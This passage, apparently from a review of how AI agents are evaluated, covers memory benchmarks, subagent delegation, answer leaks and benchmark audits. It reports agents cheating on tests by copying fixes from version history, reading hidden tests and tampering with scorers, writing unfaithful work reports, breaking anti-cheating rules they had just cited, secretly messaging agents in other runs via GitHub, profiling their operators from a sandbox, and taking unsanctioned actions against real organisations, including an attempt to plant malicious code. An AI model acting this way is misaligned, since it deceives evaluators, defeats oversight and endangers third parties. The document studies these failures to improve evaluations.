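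| Frozen snapshot that contains the fact, used for both bugs | 80% | Use of a given memory |
| First bug for training, second bug held out | 80% | Learning from one task and applying it to another |
| Linked sessions, averaged over both bugs | 60% | Performance while learning |
| Linked sessions, where both bugs must be fixed | 32% | Completion of the whole sequence |

A *reset*, which restores the memory and environment to a fixed starting state, makes the order of the tasks irrelevant and keeps one trial from helping the next. It's the natural choice for claims about a model's ability to solve unfamiliar problems, and it has security benefits. But it doesn't remove chance. Xu and colleagues' runs without memory still varied by 3.2 points. A reset can also underestimate the performance of a product that people will use with memory on.

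A frozen snapshot gives every question, or *probe*, the same memory and discards any changes afterwards. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a version of this with a separate fixed set of memories for each question. It tested 18 models as chat assistants, without tools, and found that memories often made answers worse. For the median model, irrelevant memories intruded on 53% of the questions designed to test this. On another set of questions, the median model leaned towards beliefs that the memory attributed to the user 97% of the time.

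PersistBench is a demanding test because Pulipaka and colleagues searched for combinations of memories and questions that made models fail, then kept those that also affected models they hadn't used in the search. Its failure rates therefore don't measure how often memory causes trouble in everyday use. PersistBench also doesn't test how models write memories, because it gives them memories they didn't help create.

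Evaluators can test how well an agent writes to memory by using separate training and held-out tasks. The agent builds its memory on the training tasks, and the evaluator then freezes the memory and measures performance on the held-out tasks. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) repeated this for ten rounds with three models on simulated household chores, online shopping and science experiments. The paper compared agents that stored only raw records of past attempts with agents that also stored rules and summaries drawn from those records.

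| What the agent keeps between tasks | Average success on held-out tasks |
|---|---|
| Records of past attempts | 53.5% |
| Rules and summaries | 49.0% |
| Both | 49.3% |
| Records, with rules and summaries made for each task and then discarded | 59.9% |

Adding rules and summaries to the raw records lowered the average by about 4 points. The title is still an overstatement, because every type of memory in the table did better on average than ReAct, a simple agent that keeps no memory between tasks. ReAct averaged about 41% on the same tests. Memory did hurt in some settings. For example, Llama-4-Scout succeeded on 9.4% of the science tasks with ReAct and 7.2% with both kinds of memory.

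The paper suggests that stored rules might do damage because wrong ones can recur. An agent that infers a wrong rule and follows it may infer the same rule again when it later reviews the record of its actions, so deleting the original rule doesn't remove the error. The researchers found associations consistent with this cycle, but these don't prove that it caused the lower scores. A direct comparison gives stronger evidence that keeping rules can be harmful. When Llama-4-Scout stored its rules for later household tasks instead of discarding them after use, its success rate fell from 54.7% to 26.7%. For a stronger coding model, Qwen3-Coder-Next, it fell only from 96.0% to 92.7%.

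Held-out tasks have to be related enough to the training tasks for memory to help, but new enough that the agent can't succeed by copying an earlier answer. How much learning the result demonstrates therefore depends on how much the held-out tasks differ from the training tasks.

Linked sessions test an agent's ability to carry information forward. *Benchmarking Agent Memory in Interdependent Multi-Session Agentic Tasks* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces MemoryArena, a benchmark of this kind with 701 tasks that average about seven sessions each. In one task, the agent buys a camera body in the first session and must later choose a lens that fits it. The agent's memory is empty when each task begins and persists until the task ends, so the agent may use the camera model in every later session but never receives notes from a different customer's purchases.

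Of the 13 combinations of model and memory that He and colleagues compared, the best solved an average of 20% of the tasks in each category, and none completed any group travel plans. The main results come from models released in 2025, and newer ones would probably do better.

An agent can score low on linked sessions without having forgotten anything. With its whole history in the context, Claude Sonnet 4.5 made 79% of the shopping purchases correctly but got all six right in only 12% of tasks. If each purchase had an independent 79% chance of being correct, it would have completed $0.79^6 \approx 24\%$ of the tasks, so the need to get all six right explains much of the low score. The remaining gap is consistent with He and colleagues' finding that agents did worse in later sessions.

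Missing information was not the obvious cause either, because Claude had the earlier purchases in its context. Agents also failed the travel plans with the complete history in context. External memory helped more in the web searches, where a task's history can exceed 120,000 tokens (short pieces of text). Agents with separate memory systems solved 15% of these tasks on average, compared with 4% for those that kept everything in context. Mehrotra and colleagues' approach would help to separate the possible causes. They first give the agent every earlier result it needs, and attribute errors to lost information only if the agent can do the task with those results.

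## Subagents and information shared between agents

An agent can get information from subagents working on the same task, as well as from its own persistent memory of earlier work. Together, subagents can search far more than one agent could alone, but the agent that started them usually sees only a short summary of what they found.

### How delegation changes what an agent knows

When an agent delegates, it writes an instruction, and the harness starts a subagent with that instruction as its prompt. The subagent normally has no other information about the task when it starts. It works with its own tools, often for many steps, and then writes a report, which enters the main agent's context as the result of a single action.

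Suppose the main agent delegates at step $t$. Its action $a_t$ is the instruction, which becomes the subagent's first observation $o'_1$. By its $n$th step, the subagent has the context

$$c'_n = (o'_1, a'_1, \ldots, a'_{n-1}, o'_n)$$

The subagent writes a report $r$ from its context $c'_n$, and the main agent receives $o_{t+1} = r$. The rest of $c'_n$ stays outside the main agent's context.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 describes a harness, used for BrowseComp's 1,266 questions, in which the main agent depends entirely on its subagents' reports. The main agent can only start subagents, which can search the web, open pages and run code.

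Each of these subagents has a context window of 200,000 tokens, so ten of them could hold two million tokens. The harness summarises the main agent's context when it reaches 50,000 tokens. Even if that context contained only the subagents' reports, it would be a fortieth of the size of what the subagents could hold. Delegation therefore lets the main agent draw on a much larger search, but most of what the search found never reaches it.

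A subagent's report may omit the source of a claim. If a subagent reports that a company closed in 1987, it may have read this in a newspaper archive, copied it from a page that reprints the benchmark's answers, or guessed. The sentence in the report could be the same in all three cases. A subagent may also read a leaked answer, leave it out of its report, and still recommend a line of research that leads straight to it. An audit therefore has to include the subagents' logs.

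Reports can mislead even when everything in them happened. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) found that unfaithful claims were common in the reports it sampled, and notes that a report is often the only account a later agent has of the work. In one case, an agent merged some code, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result and reported "Done." But it had uploaded the code to a different branch from the one under review, so it hadn't delivered the work the user asked for. Similarly, a subagent's report on a web search could list several real pages even though the subagent found its answer somewhere else.

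A main agent can also fail to pass on information that its subagents need. If the evaluator's prompt forbids using published solutions and the main agent leaves this rule out of its instructions, a subagent may look one up, unaware of the rule. The main agent may then submit the solution without knowing where it came from. This would be solution contamination under CAISI's definition, although neither agent knowingly broke a rule.

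### The chance that at least one subagent meets a leak

Suppose each subagent has a 0.5% chance of meeting a leak during a task, and the main agent starts ten of them. If the chances are independent, the probability that at least one subagent meets a leak is

$$1 - (1 - 0.005)^{10} \approx 4.9\%$$

*From Spark to Fire* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar formula to model how a false claim spreads between agents. It multiplies the chance that each sender holds the claim by the chance $\beta$ that the recipient then adopts it. The same adjustment is useful here, because a leak that a subagent encounters may never reach the main agent. If subagents passed on half of the leaks they encountered, the main agent's risk of receiving at least one would be $1 - (1 - 0.0025)^{10} \approx 2.5\%$.

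A single agent that ran the same ten searches would also have roughly a 4.9% chance of coming across a leak, so the figure doesn't mean that delegation is inherently ten times as risky as working alone. Delegation raises the risk when it leads to more searching, which is often why people use it.

The assumption of independence is also doubtful. The subagents usually work on parts of the same question, and they often share a model and a search engine, so they are likely to find some of the same pages. Leaks also cluster, because some benchmark questions have many copies online and others have none. Suppose 1% of questions have a copy online, and each subagent has a 50% chance of finding it on those questions and no chance on the rest. Each subagent's overall risk is still 0.5%, but the chance that at least one of the ten finds a copy is now only

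$$0.01 \times (1 - 0.5^{10}) \approx 1.0\%$$

If each of ten subagents has a 0.5% risk of encountering a leak on a task, the risk that at least one does is between 0.5%, if they all encounter the same leaks, and 5%, if no two ever encounter a leak on the same task. The 4.9% figure, which assumes the subagents' risks are independent, is almost at the top of this range, so it probably overstates the risk.

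Clustering can also make one source look like several on the questions it affects. In the example, an average of five subagents would find the copy of each leaked question. The main agent could then receive five reports with the same answer and treat their agreement as strong confirmation. Unless the reports name their sources, the main agent cannot tell that all five came from one page.

### The revised BrowseComp scores for Opus 4.6

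Anthropic tested Opus 4.6 on BrowseComp both as a single agent and with subagents. In March 2026, it revised both scores after improving its cheating detection system. In some runs, the agents had accessed the benchmark's materials.

| | Single agent | With subagents |
|---|---|---|
| Original score | 83.97% | 86.81% |
| Cases flagged by the improved system | 3 that the original system had missed | 11 |
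| What Anthropic did | Marked all 3 answers wrong | Blocked the leaks and ran the 11 questions again, with 8 still correct |
| Revised score | 83.73% | 86.57% |

The counts of eleven multi-agent cases and three single-agent cases don't show how much more common subagents made leaks. The single-agent count excludes any cases that the original system had already caught. Anthropic doesn't describe the eleven cases as additional, so they may be the total for the multi-agent harness. The two harnesses also had different limits on how much text the agents could process.

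The drops in score aren't comparable either, although both are 0.24 percentage points, or three questions out of 1,266. The agent with subagents got to answer its flagged questions without the leaks, while the single agent did not. If Anthropic had marked all eleven answers wrong, the score with subagents would have fallen to 85.94%, and its lead over the single agent would have shrunk from 2.8 points to 2.2. If Anthropic had instead rerun the single agent's three flagged questions, some of those answers might still have been correct.

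Rerunning the questions is the better way to estimate what an agent would have scored without leaks. The eight correct answers suggest that Opus 4.6 could usually solve these questions legitimately, though eleven questions are too few for a precise rate. The revision is good evidence that the detected leaks had little effect on either score, but it is not evidence about whether delegation makes leaks more likely.

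### Why a main agent may believe a subagent too easily

A main agent that receives a claim has to decide whether to rely on it. Wang and Mannby (2026), in *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent*, studied this decision using false claims. False claims make acceptance easy to detect, because an agent that normally answers correctly will give the wrong answer if it accepts one.

The researchers wrote 180 short fictional facts, such as who designed a treaty, and stored each one in a folder of files. They then added forged records that contradicted the genuine ones. A careful reader could notice that every forgery was older than the record it claimed to correct and lacked a reference line found in all the genuine records. One type of forgery was an annotation in which a senior archivist claimed that others had misread the record. Another was a set of five documents that supported each other.

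The test used two commercial coding harnesses. In Claude Code, the main agent was Opus 5 and the weaker subagent was Haiku 4.5. In Codex, the main agent was GPT-5.6 Sol and the weaker subagent was GPT-5.6 Terra. The table shows how many of the 180 facts the agents got wrong because of the forgeries.

| Harness and forgery | Strong model alone | Weak model alone | Strong model with weak subagent | Strong model with equally strong subagent |
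|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, annotation | 1 | 22 | 20 | 0 |
| Claude Code, five documents | 1 | 136 | 75 | 0 |
| Codex, annotation | 0 | 58 | 44 | 1 |
| Codex, five documents | 99 | Not tested | 122 | Not tested |

The results with equally strong subagents suggest that the errors came mainly from the weaker reader, not from delegation itself. Delegating to a weak subagent also caused no errors when the folder contained no forgery. The paper's title slightly overstates the findings. With five forged documents in Claude Code, the combined system made far fewer errors than the weak model alone. A strong main agent isn't always safe either, since GPT-5.6 Sol working without a subagent was misled by the five documents on more than half of the facts.

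The claim's apparent source also affected whether models adopted it. The researchers delivered a forged report either as a subagent's result or as a message from a peer, meaning another agent to which the main agent had not delegated work. Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 adopted the false claim when it came from the subagent but never when it came from the peer. In a control where the two messages had identical text, models adopted the claim in 102 of 120 trials (85%) when it came from a subagent and in 18 of 39 (46%) when it came from a peer.

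The peer group in this control is small, but the 95% confidence interval for its rate is about 32% to 61%, well below 85%. The sender's role therefore seems to affect trust, although Wang and Mannby attribute roughly half of the apparent gap to the text rather than the role. A main agent may trust a subagent more because it requested the report and receives it in the same form as any other tool output.

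In the Claude Code transcripts, the reports may have lost a warning about the forged documents. When Opus 5 opened the five forged documents itself, it pointed out the missing reference line in all 180 trials, but Haiku 4.5's reports mentioned it in only 96 of 180. Opus 5 then adopted the false claim in 21 of those 96 trials (22%), compared with 54 of the 84 trials (64%) in which the report left the warning out. This suggests that losing the warning made errors more likely, but the researchers didn't control what the reports contained. With the annotation, reports that left out the warning were not significantly more likely to lead to an error.

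Opus 5 also did less checking after it delegated. In the trials with five documents, it averaged 3.2 turns with tools, compared with 6.3 when it read the files itself. Wang and Mannby suggest that a model that delegates can still check a claim but no longer has an occasion to. They present this as a hypothesis, because their design can't separate the effect of fewer checks from the effect of seeing a report instead of the files.

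These experiments didn't involve benchmark answers, so they are only indirect evidence about leaks. A leaked answer is usually correct, which gives the main agent even less reason to doubt it. A main agent that would recognise a copy of the benchmark if it opened the page itself might accept an answer from that page as ordinary research when a subagent reports it.

### How errors pass along a chain

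Reports often pass through more than two agents. In another experiment, Wang and Mannby had an attacker try to mislead a worker agent, which then reported its conclusion to a third agent. The third agent saw neither the attack nor the original record. When the worker had accepted the false claim, the third agent repeated it in 751 of 757 trials, even though the five models in this role included Opus 5 and GPT-5.5. When the researchers also gave the third agent the original record, it made no errors in 780 trials, so the models could evidently judge the claim when they had something to check it against.

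A check at the end of a chain of agents may come too late to catch an early error. *The Hallucination Snowball* (2026) describes four AI agents, a researcher, an analyst, a writer and a reviewer, each of which receives only the previous agent's text. The researcher gives a company's costs as $71.2 billion when the true figure is $63.1 billion, and the analyst uses the wrong figure to calculate an 8.3% increase. A reviewer that sees only the increase can't tell that the original figure was wrong. In the paper's tests, 60.7% of errors survived a chain with no checks, and 58.4% survived when an agent checked the final output.

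Agents in other systems recover more often. *Trace-Level Analysis of Information Contamination in Multi-Agent Systems* (Mazhar, Suri and Galhotra, 2026) compares 614 pairs of runs on 32 tasks. Both runs in a pair attempted the same task, but in one of them the researchers damaged information that agents had extracted from files, for example by swapping columns in a table or adding noise to scanned text.

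| Effect of the damaged information | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| Agents changed course but reached the same result | 40.3% |
| Agents followed nearly the same course but reached a different result | 15.3% |
| Both the course and the result changed | 39.9% |
| Neither changed | 4.5% |

In one run from the first group, agents encountered corrupted numbers in a spreadsheet and took nine steps instead of three, recalculating and checking facts until they reached the original result. These agents could go back to their tools, unlike the third agent in Wang and Mannby's chain. That may explain much of the difference between the two studies, although the studies also used different errors and tasks. Mazhar and colleagues caution that the exact rates depend on their harness.

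The runs in the second row are the hardest to detect because the agents behaved almost normally and used about as much compute as in the undamaged run. An evaluator who looks only for detours and repeated attempts would miss them.

Correct answers can also hide false information that agents have shared. In *Right Answers, Wrong States*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) divided the facts of medical cases and disasters among several agents and added misleading evidence. Across 21 combinations of model and setting, the agents got 64.7% of the questions right but scored only 43.1% on reconstructing the true facts, as many questions didn't depend on the facts that were wrong. Even when all the information was reliable, dividing it lowered the reconstruction score by about 34% in both of the settings examined, compared with a system that had the complete facts, while accuracy on the questions fell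 by only 7% and 12%.

If the harness saves this shared information for later tasks, a false fact that did not affect one answer may affect a later one. Leaked answers may also carry over. A subagent working on one question might find the answers to a whole benchmark, and the main agent might need only one of them at the time but have the rest available for later questions.

Such influences can be hard to trace afterwards. *Upstream Influence, Downstream Re-Anchoring in LLM Agent Chains* (2026) asked chains of three commercial models whether voters should remove Taiwanese officials from office. Some models saw a small set of real social media comments that favoured one side. The comments shifted those models' judgements, but the models almost never repeated the comments' claims in the reasons they passed on. Searching agents' messages for text from a known leak could likewise miss its influence,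 because an agent can pass on a conclusion without repeating any of the words that led to it.

*Hallucination Cascade* (2026) tries to make errors easier to trace by splitting each agent's output into single claims and following them from one agent to the next. In the 95 failed runs studied in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), a median of five recorded handovers or other steps separated an error's origin from its first visible symptom. Typically, an agent formed a false belief and sent it to another agent, which acted on it. Since the study covers only failed runs, it can't show how often agents corrected such errors in time.

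Weaker evidence suggests that contamination grows along a chain of agents. *Persistent Semantic Entities in Tool-Augmented LLM Systems* (Wang, 2026) reports that it rose from 40% to 75% over four agents. The scenarios were artificial, and the paper withdraws several of its earlier statistical tests, so the size of the increase may differ in other systems.

### When separate attempts exchange information

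A main agent and its subagents work together on one attempt, but evaluators also run many attempts in parallel, score each one separately, and expect no contact between them. If a subagent tells the main agent that the calendar program requires timezone-aware times, that message is part of the work the evaluator is scoring. The same message from an agent in a separate attempt is a leak, even though the fact is true and the sender discovered it honestly, because the receiving agent's score would then partly measure the sender's work.

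Agents in separate runs can share information through anything that one run can write and another can read, which Lampson called storage. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. A reset before each attempt would not prevent such an exchange, because the attempts run at the same time.

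Sharing information between attempts can greatly inflate the average score. Suppose ten agents attempt the same task, and each has a 5% chance of solving it alone. The expected score is 5%, and the chance that at least one agent succeeds (pass@10) is $1 - 0.95^{10} \approx 40\%$. Now suppose that any agent that finds the solution shares it in time for the others to use it. All ten agents then succeed if any one does, so the expected score rises to about 40%. Pass@10 doesn't change, because sharing helps only after one agent has found the solution.

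Sharing also lets a rare leak affect many attempts. If each of 1,000 isolated attempts has an independent 0.5% chance of finding a leak, about five will find one. If the agents making those attempts can communicate, there is a 99.3% chance that at least one will find a leak and be able to tell the rest. A leaked answer helps only attempts at the same task, but information about how the scorer works could help with every task.

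Evaluators usually calculate the uncertainty of a score on the assumption that attempts are independent. If the results of any two attempts have a correlation of $\rho$, then $n$ attempts provide only as much information about the average as

$$n_{\mathrm{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With 100 attempts and a correlation of just 0.1, this is about 9. For a score near 50%, the standard error is then about 16.5 percentage points, not the 5 points that the usual formula gives. Running more attempts wouldn't help much, because at this correlation even an unlimited number would provide no more information than ten independent attempts.

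This correction accounts only for the uncertainty and doesn't remove the inflation. Both problems can affect comparisons between models. If two models run at the same time on systems that let them communicate, the weaker one may use solutions the stronger one found, which would make the gap between their scores smaller than the gap in their abilities.

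## Closing a channel and checking that it is closed

An evaluator can block the path an agent used to reach an answer, but the agent may be able to get the same answer another way. A *channel* is the availability of a piece of protected information to the agent by any means, and a *route* is one way of reaching that information. In the calendar example, an agent might find the developers' repair in the version history, in a newer release, on a website or in a note from an earlier attempt. Deleting the version history closes only one of these four routes.

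Luo and colleagues at Scale AI define two kinds of closure, each with its own test. *Route closure* holds if repeating a recorded exploit on the repaired task no longer retrieves the protected information. *Empirical channel closure* holds if no new attempt reaches the information by any route. Evaluators can establish empirical channel closure only for the agents, harnesses and number of attempts they have tried, so a stronger agent may still reach the information.

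### What each measure leaves open

Evaluators can block an agent's access to information, remove the information, or use tasks whose answers nobody has published. The table shows how the main measures affect tools, memory and subagents.

| Measure | Tools | Memory | Subagents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocklist of websites | Stops visits to listed sites, but not to copies elsewhere | No effect on saved notes | Works if their traffic passes through the same filter |
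| Allow-list of websites | Stops visits to all other sites, but an approved site may hold the answer | No effect on saved notes | Works if their traffic passes through the same filter |
| No network | Stops searches and downloads, but not the reading of local files | No effect on saved notes | Works if they run inside the same sealed environment |
| Fixed document collection | Limits search to documents the evaluator can check | No effect on saved notes | Works if they have no other search tool |
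| Private or new tasks | Leave little to find until someone publishes a solution | Old notes can't contain the answer before the first attempt | Leave little to find, as for the main agent |
| Removal of later history | Removes one copy of the repair | No effect on saved notes | Protects any that use the same files |
| Reset before each attempt | Restores the machine, but not outside websites | Removes notes and leftover files | Removes files they left, but doesn't separate attempts that run at the same time |
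| Scorer kept apart from the agent | Keeps hidden tests and results out of reach | Notes may still describe the scorer | Works if they can't reach the scorer either |
| Limits on what subagents inherit | No effect on the main agent's tools | Can keep subagents away from shared notes | Stops them having more access than the main agent |

A blocklist suits a test that needs most of the web, but the evaluator has to know where the copies of the answer are. In one task that Luo and colleagues repaired, three models had fetched the same content from different repositories, so blocking one address would have achieved little. An allow-list permits only named sites, which avoids this problem. But a site the agent needs may also hold the answer, like the package registries that Cursor's strict harness left open. Evaluators can narrow the list for each task. According to Luo and colleagues, DeepSeek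 uses task-specific network policies in the system that trains its agents.

An agent with no network access can still learn a lot from the machine it runs on. In April 2026, AISI described an experiment in which it ran OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in a sandbox, an isolated environment for running untrusted programs. Despite AISI's initial countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred the identity of one of its human operators and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research. An agent that can do this can probably also work out that it is being tested.

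Evaluators can let agents search without the live web by giving them a fixed document collection. BrowseComp-Plus does this for questions from BrowseComp. The evaluator can check the documents for copies of the questions, and every model searches the same pages. However, the evaluator has to guess which documents an honest search might need. An agent with a good idea can't confirm it if the relevant page is missing.

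A reset restores only what the evaluator controls. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a cyber exercise in which agents had internet access. One agent left public messages on GitHub for others working on the same challenge. The messages included instructions for reusing accounts and files it had left behind, and later agents found and used them. GitHub had in effect become a shared memory that wiping the test machines would not have cleared.

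Limits on subagents are most reliable when they don't depend on the main agent passing on a rule. For example, a network block on the test machine applies to every program running there. It won't affect subagents or web searches that the harness runs on another company's servers, so evaluators still have to check where everything runs.

### How far instructions reduce cheating

The easiest measure is to tell the agent what it may not do. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 22 models on 23 capture-the-flag exercises from Cybench. The agents had a shell and web tools, and each model attempted each exercise once under each of three prompts. The baseline prompt didn't mention cheating. The standard prompt told agents to solve the exercise legitimately and not to look for the answer online or in the exercise's infrastructure. The severe prompt listed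 prohibited actions and warned that a correct answer obtained through them would count as a failure.

An AI judge and a pattern-matching program checked every transcript, and a person resolved the remaining disagreements. The standard column covers 21 models because one model's run contained no valid attempts.

| | Baseline | Standard | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks on which the agent tried to cheat | 33.0% | 18.6% | 8.5% |
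| Total passes | 210 | 204 | 185 |
| Passes that involved cheating | 78 (37.1%) | 30 (14.7%) | 11 (5.9%) |
| Tasks solved without cheating | 26.1% | 36.0% | 34.4% |
| Attempts that used the web to cheat | 161 | 76 | 25 |
| Attempts that searched the agent's own machine for the answer | 15 | 29 | 20 |

Instructions clearly help, but eight models still passed at least one task by cheating under the severe prompt. The prompts worked much better against web searches than against searches of the machine, which became slightly more common. Seven models that had not searched the machine under the baseline prompt did so under the severe one. Both anti-cheating prompts mentioned places where an answer might be, which may have led some models to look there, though this is only a guess. In seven cases under the severe prompt, the agent referred to the rule in its reasoning and then broke it.

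Kouremetis and colleagues suggest that the instructions may redirect effort towards honest work, since the share of tasks solved without cheating rose. Part of this rise probably comes from the counting method, which gives a model no credit for an honest solution if it looked up an answer it could have worked out. The baseline figure of 26.1% is therefore likely to understate what the models could do. The total number of passes fell between the baseline and severe prompts, which is consistent with the models being unable to solve some of the tasks they had passed by cheating.

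Kouremetis and colleagues estimate that two runs of the same model could differ by about four of the 23 tasks through chance alone, so the results for single models are uncertain. Their definition of cheating includes failed attempts and web searches that name the competition a task came from, which partly explains why their rates are so much higher than the 0.3% that CAISI found in its Cybench logs.

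Even so, such an instruction is worth including, because it takes almost no effort and removes doubt about what the evaluator wants.

### Scale AI's audit of 3,810 passes

Luo and colleagues examined what agents did in evaluation runs where many channels were still open. They collected 3,810 passing trajectories in 29 cohorts, each consisting of one model on one benchmark. The five benchmarks cover repairing programs, writing tests, working at a command line, using online tools and doing professional computer work.

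Judging begins with a program that scans each trajectory for signs of trouble, such as use of the version history, outside websites or files connected with scoring. If the agent used the version history, the program compares what it read with what it submitted. A language model then reads the trajectory, whether or not the scan flagged anything, and labels the pass legitimate, unearned or a violation. A violation is an unearned pass with direct evidence that the agent knowingly bypassed the evaluation or misrepresented its work, and that this affected the score or was meant to.

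Another judge then challenges the label. If the label was "legitimate", this judge looks for a violation without seeing the original verdict. Otherwise it sees the verdict and the reasons for it, and checks whether the evidence supports them. If the judges disagree, a different model decides. Disagreements changed the result in 7.9% of cases.

The category of unearned passes without a violation is useful because some bad passes involve neither a leak nor dishonesty. In one case, an agent wrote all seven requested tests but put them in a new file instead of the required one, and the scorer accepted them. This calls for a better scorer, and cutting off the agent's web access would not prevent it.

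To check the judges, two of the researchers separately labelled 39 trajectories. They agreed on whether a pass was legitimate in 34 cases (87%) and on the three-way label in 31 (79%). The 87% is less impressive than it sounds. Cohen's kappa corrects the observed agreement $p_o$ for the agreement $p_e$ expected by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $\kappa$ was only 0.25, which implies that chance alone would have produced about 83% agreement, because both people gave most trajectories the same label. On the three-way label $\kappa$ was 0.54. The AI judges matched the two people in all 31 cases where the people agreed with each other, but this does not test the judges on the cases people found difficult.

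Violation rates were highest on SWE-Bench Pro. The table compares Anthropic's Opus and Fable models with OpenAI's GPT models on that benchmark, but the two companies' models attempted different sets of tasks.

| Model | Attempts per task | Passed tasks compared | Tasks with a violation | Rate (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | 3 | 49 | 12 | 24% (15–38%) |
| Fable 5 | 1 | 49 | 36 | 73% (60–84%) |
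| Fable 5.1 | 1 | 36 | 4 | 11% (4–25%) |
| GPT-5.1 Codex | 1 | 104 | 2 | 2% (1–7%) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1 | 104 | 71 | 68% (59–76%) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1 | 96 | 0 | 0% (0–4%) |

A task counts as a violation if any passing attempt at it was a violation. Opus 4.7 had three attempts at each task and Fable 5 had one, so the table may understate the rise in violations between them. The count for GPT-5.1 Codex excludes another 29 passes that were unearned but lacked enough evidence of a deliberate exploit. On the other four benchmarks, no model's violation rate exceeded 13%.

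Luo and colleagues warn against reading the table as a history of the models' honesty, because they did not normalise the configurations. Some models may have had access to the version history or the web when others did not. A rate of 0% could mean that GPT-6 Astra left the developers' fixes alone or that it couldn't reach them. Most of the recent fall came from fewer violations involving version history, which fits either explanation. Luo and colleagues don't attribute the fall to better alignment.

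The comparison also has a selection effect, because a model that stops copying may fail the task, and failed tasks are excluded. Fable 5.1 failed 13 of the 49 tasks that Fable 5 had passed, and Fable 5 had committed violations on 12 of those 13. On the 36 tasks that both models passed, Fable 5's violation rate was still 67%, so selection explains only about 7 points of the drop.

The raw scores could mislead in the other direction, by making the newer model look much worse at programming. Fable 5 passed 52 of the 70 tasks it attempted, while Fable 5.1 passed 36, but much of that difference may come from Fable 5.1 copying less.

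### Patch, replay and try again

Luo and colleagues then repaired three of the tasks. For each, they made the smallest change that would block the exploit, rebuilt the task and replayed the agent's recorded actions. They also checked that the reference solution still received full credit. Finally, they ran agents on the repaired task again and put any new passes through the same judging stages.

In one SWE-Bench Pro task, an agent had copied the developers' fix from the version history. A person and an automated system each made a repair that removed the fix from the environment. After either repair, replaying the agent's exploit failed, and agents solved the task honestly. The task's configuration also named the commit containing the fix, in a field that the harness never used. Editing that field would have looked like a repair but changed nothing, because a patch has to act on something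 the harness enforces.

In another task, from the benchmark Agents' Last Exam, agents had to reconstruct a description of an industrial robot from files showing the shapes of its parts. Three models had earlier found the same description in different places online. Luo and colleagues cut off the outside network and gave each model three new attempts. This made the task much harder, but an agent could still solve it. Only one of the nine attempts, by Fable 5, passed, and the judges found it legitimate. Another model came close, with a best score of 0.968 out of 1.

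The last repair shows why a replay isn't enough to confirm that a channel is closed. An agent had read a protected commit in the version history of another SWE-Bench Pro task. An early patch blocked that route, and the replay then retrieved nothing. But a readable copy of the hidden test remained elsewhere in the image, and one of seven new attempts read it. After the researchers removed this copy, two models made new attempts. One attempt passed legitimately, and none reached the protected information.

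A few clean attempts are weak evidence that a channel is closed. If agents find a remaining route in one attempt out of seven, as in that task, four new attempts would all miss it with probability $(6/7)^4 \approx 54\%$, and 20 would all miss it about 5% of the time. Luo and colleagues present their repairs as a proof of concept, and three tasks from two benchmarks are too few to show how often repairs work in general.

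Evaluators also need to check that agents can still pass the repaired task. If the reference solution passes, the scorer accepts one known answer, but an agent may be unable to find that answer or any other. If no agent passes honestly, Luo and colleagues call the task sealed but not yet validated for reuse.

### Looking for weaknesses before the first test

These repairs began only after an agent had used an exploit, so at least one score had already been affected. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes searching a benchmark for weaknesses before anyone relies on it. The paper's tool, BenchJack, directs a coding agent to study how a benchmark runs and scores its tasks, look for eight kinds of flaw, and build a working exploit. The exploit must go through the benchmark's official entry point and use only information and actions available to a tested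 model.

BenchJack found 219 flaws in ten popular benchmarks and achieved near-perfect scores on nine of them without solving a task. Most often, this was possible because the agent and scorer shared an environment or because the scorer trusted output the agent could alter. On SWE-bench Verified, for example, a submission could change how the tests reported their own results. This kind of grader gaming requires no leaked answer. Answers within the agent's reach were a major flaw in two of the ten benchmarks, WebArena and MLE-Bench. Removing every answer is therefore not enough to secure a benchmark if the agent can still tamper with the scorer.

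An audit of this kind shows what agents could do, which may differ greatly from what they actually do. BenchJack could exploit almost every task in Terminal-Bench, but the highest violation rate that Luo and colleagues found on Terminal-Bench 2.1 was 13%. The audit is therefore a poor way to estimate how inflated existing scores are. It's more useful as a list of weaknesses that a more capable agent, or one trained to maximise its score, might find later.

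Wang and colleagues also had a coding agent patch the flaws. The original exploits then almost stopped working, but when BenchJack audited the patched benchmarks again, it often found another exploit. Only four of the patches cut the share of exploitable tasks by more than half. Benchmarks that ran the agent and the scorer together remained badly exposed, and Wang and colleagues argue that such designs need to be rebuilt rather than patched.

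Repeated rounds worked better on four benchmarks with sounder designs. Three rounds of auditing and patching brought the exploitable share below 10% on all four, and to zero on WebArena and OSWorld. As with empirical channel closure, zero means only that this auditor found nothing more. Evaluators should probably repeat the audit when much stronger agents appear, since a benchmark that was safe for earlier models may not be safe for them.

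Patches can also make a benchmark unfair by rejecting legitimate solutions. Luo and colleagues describe a related method, the hacker-fixer loop, in which one agent attacks a task, another repairs the scorer, and a third checks that legitimate solutions still pass. On the benchmark KernelBench, the loop reduced the attacker's success rate from 62% to zero.

### Isolation and realism

Sealing the environment can also deprive the agent of ordinary tools. When Fable 5 solved the robot task without a network, it couldn't install the usual package for reading the shape files, so it wrote its own program to read them, which few engineers would have to do at work. A pass under those conditions is impressive, but a failure might only show that the agent lacked a standard package.

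AISI used to accept the risks of open internet access in its cyber exercises because it wanted to measure what models could do with the resources of a capable human attacker, and agents needed the internet to download tools. In July 2026, it ran one challenge 122 times with seven models. In 10 of these runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, including an attempt to insert malicious code into a public software project. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but said that several of the actions had come close to succeeding.

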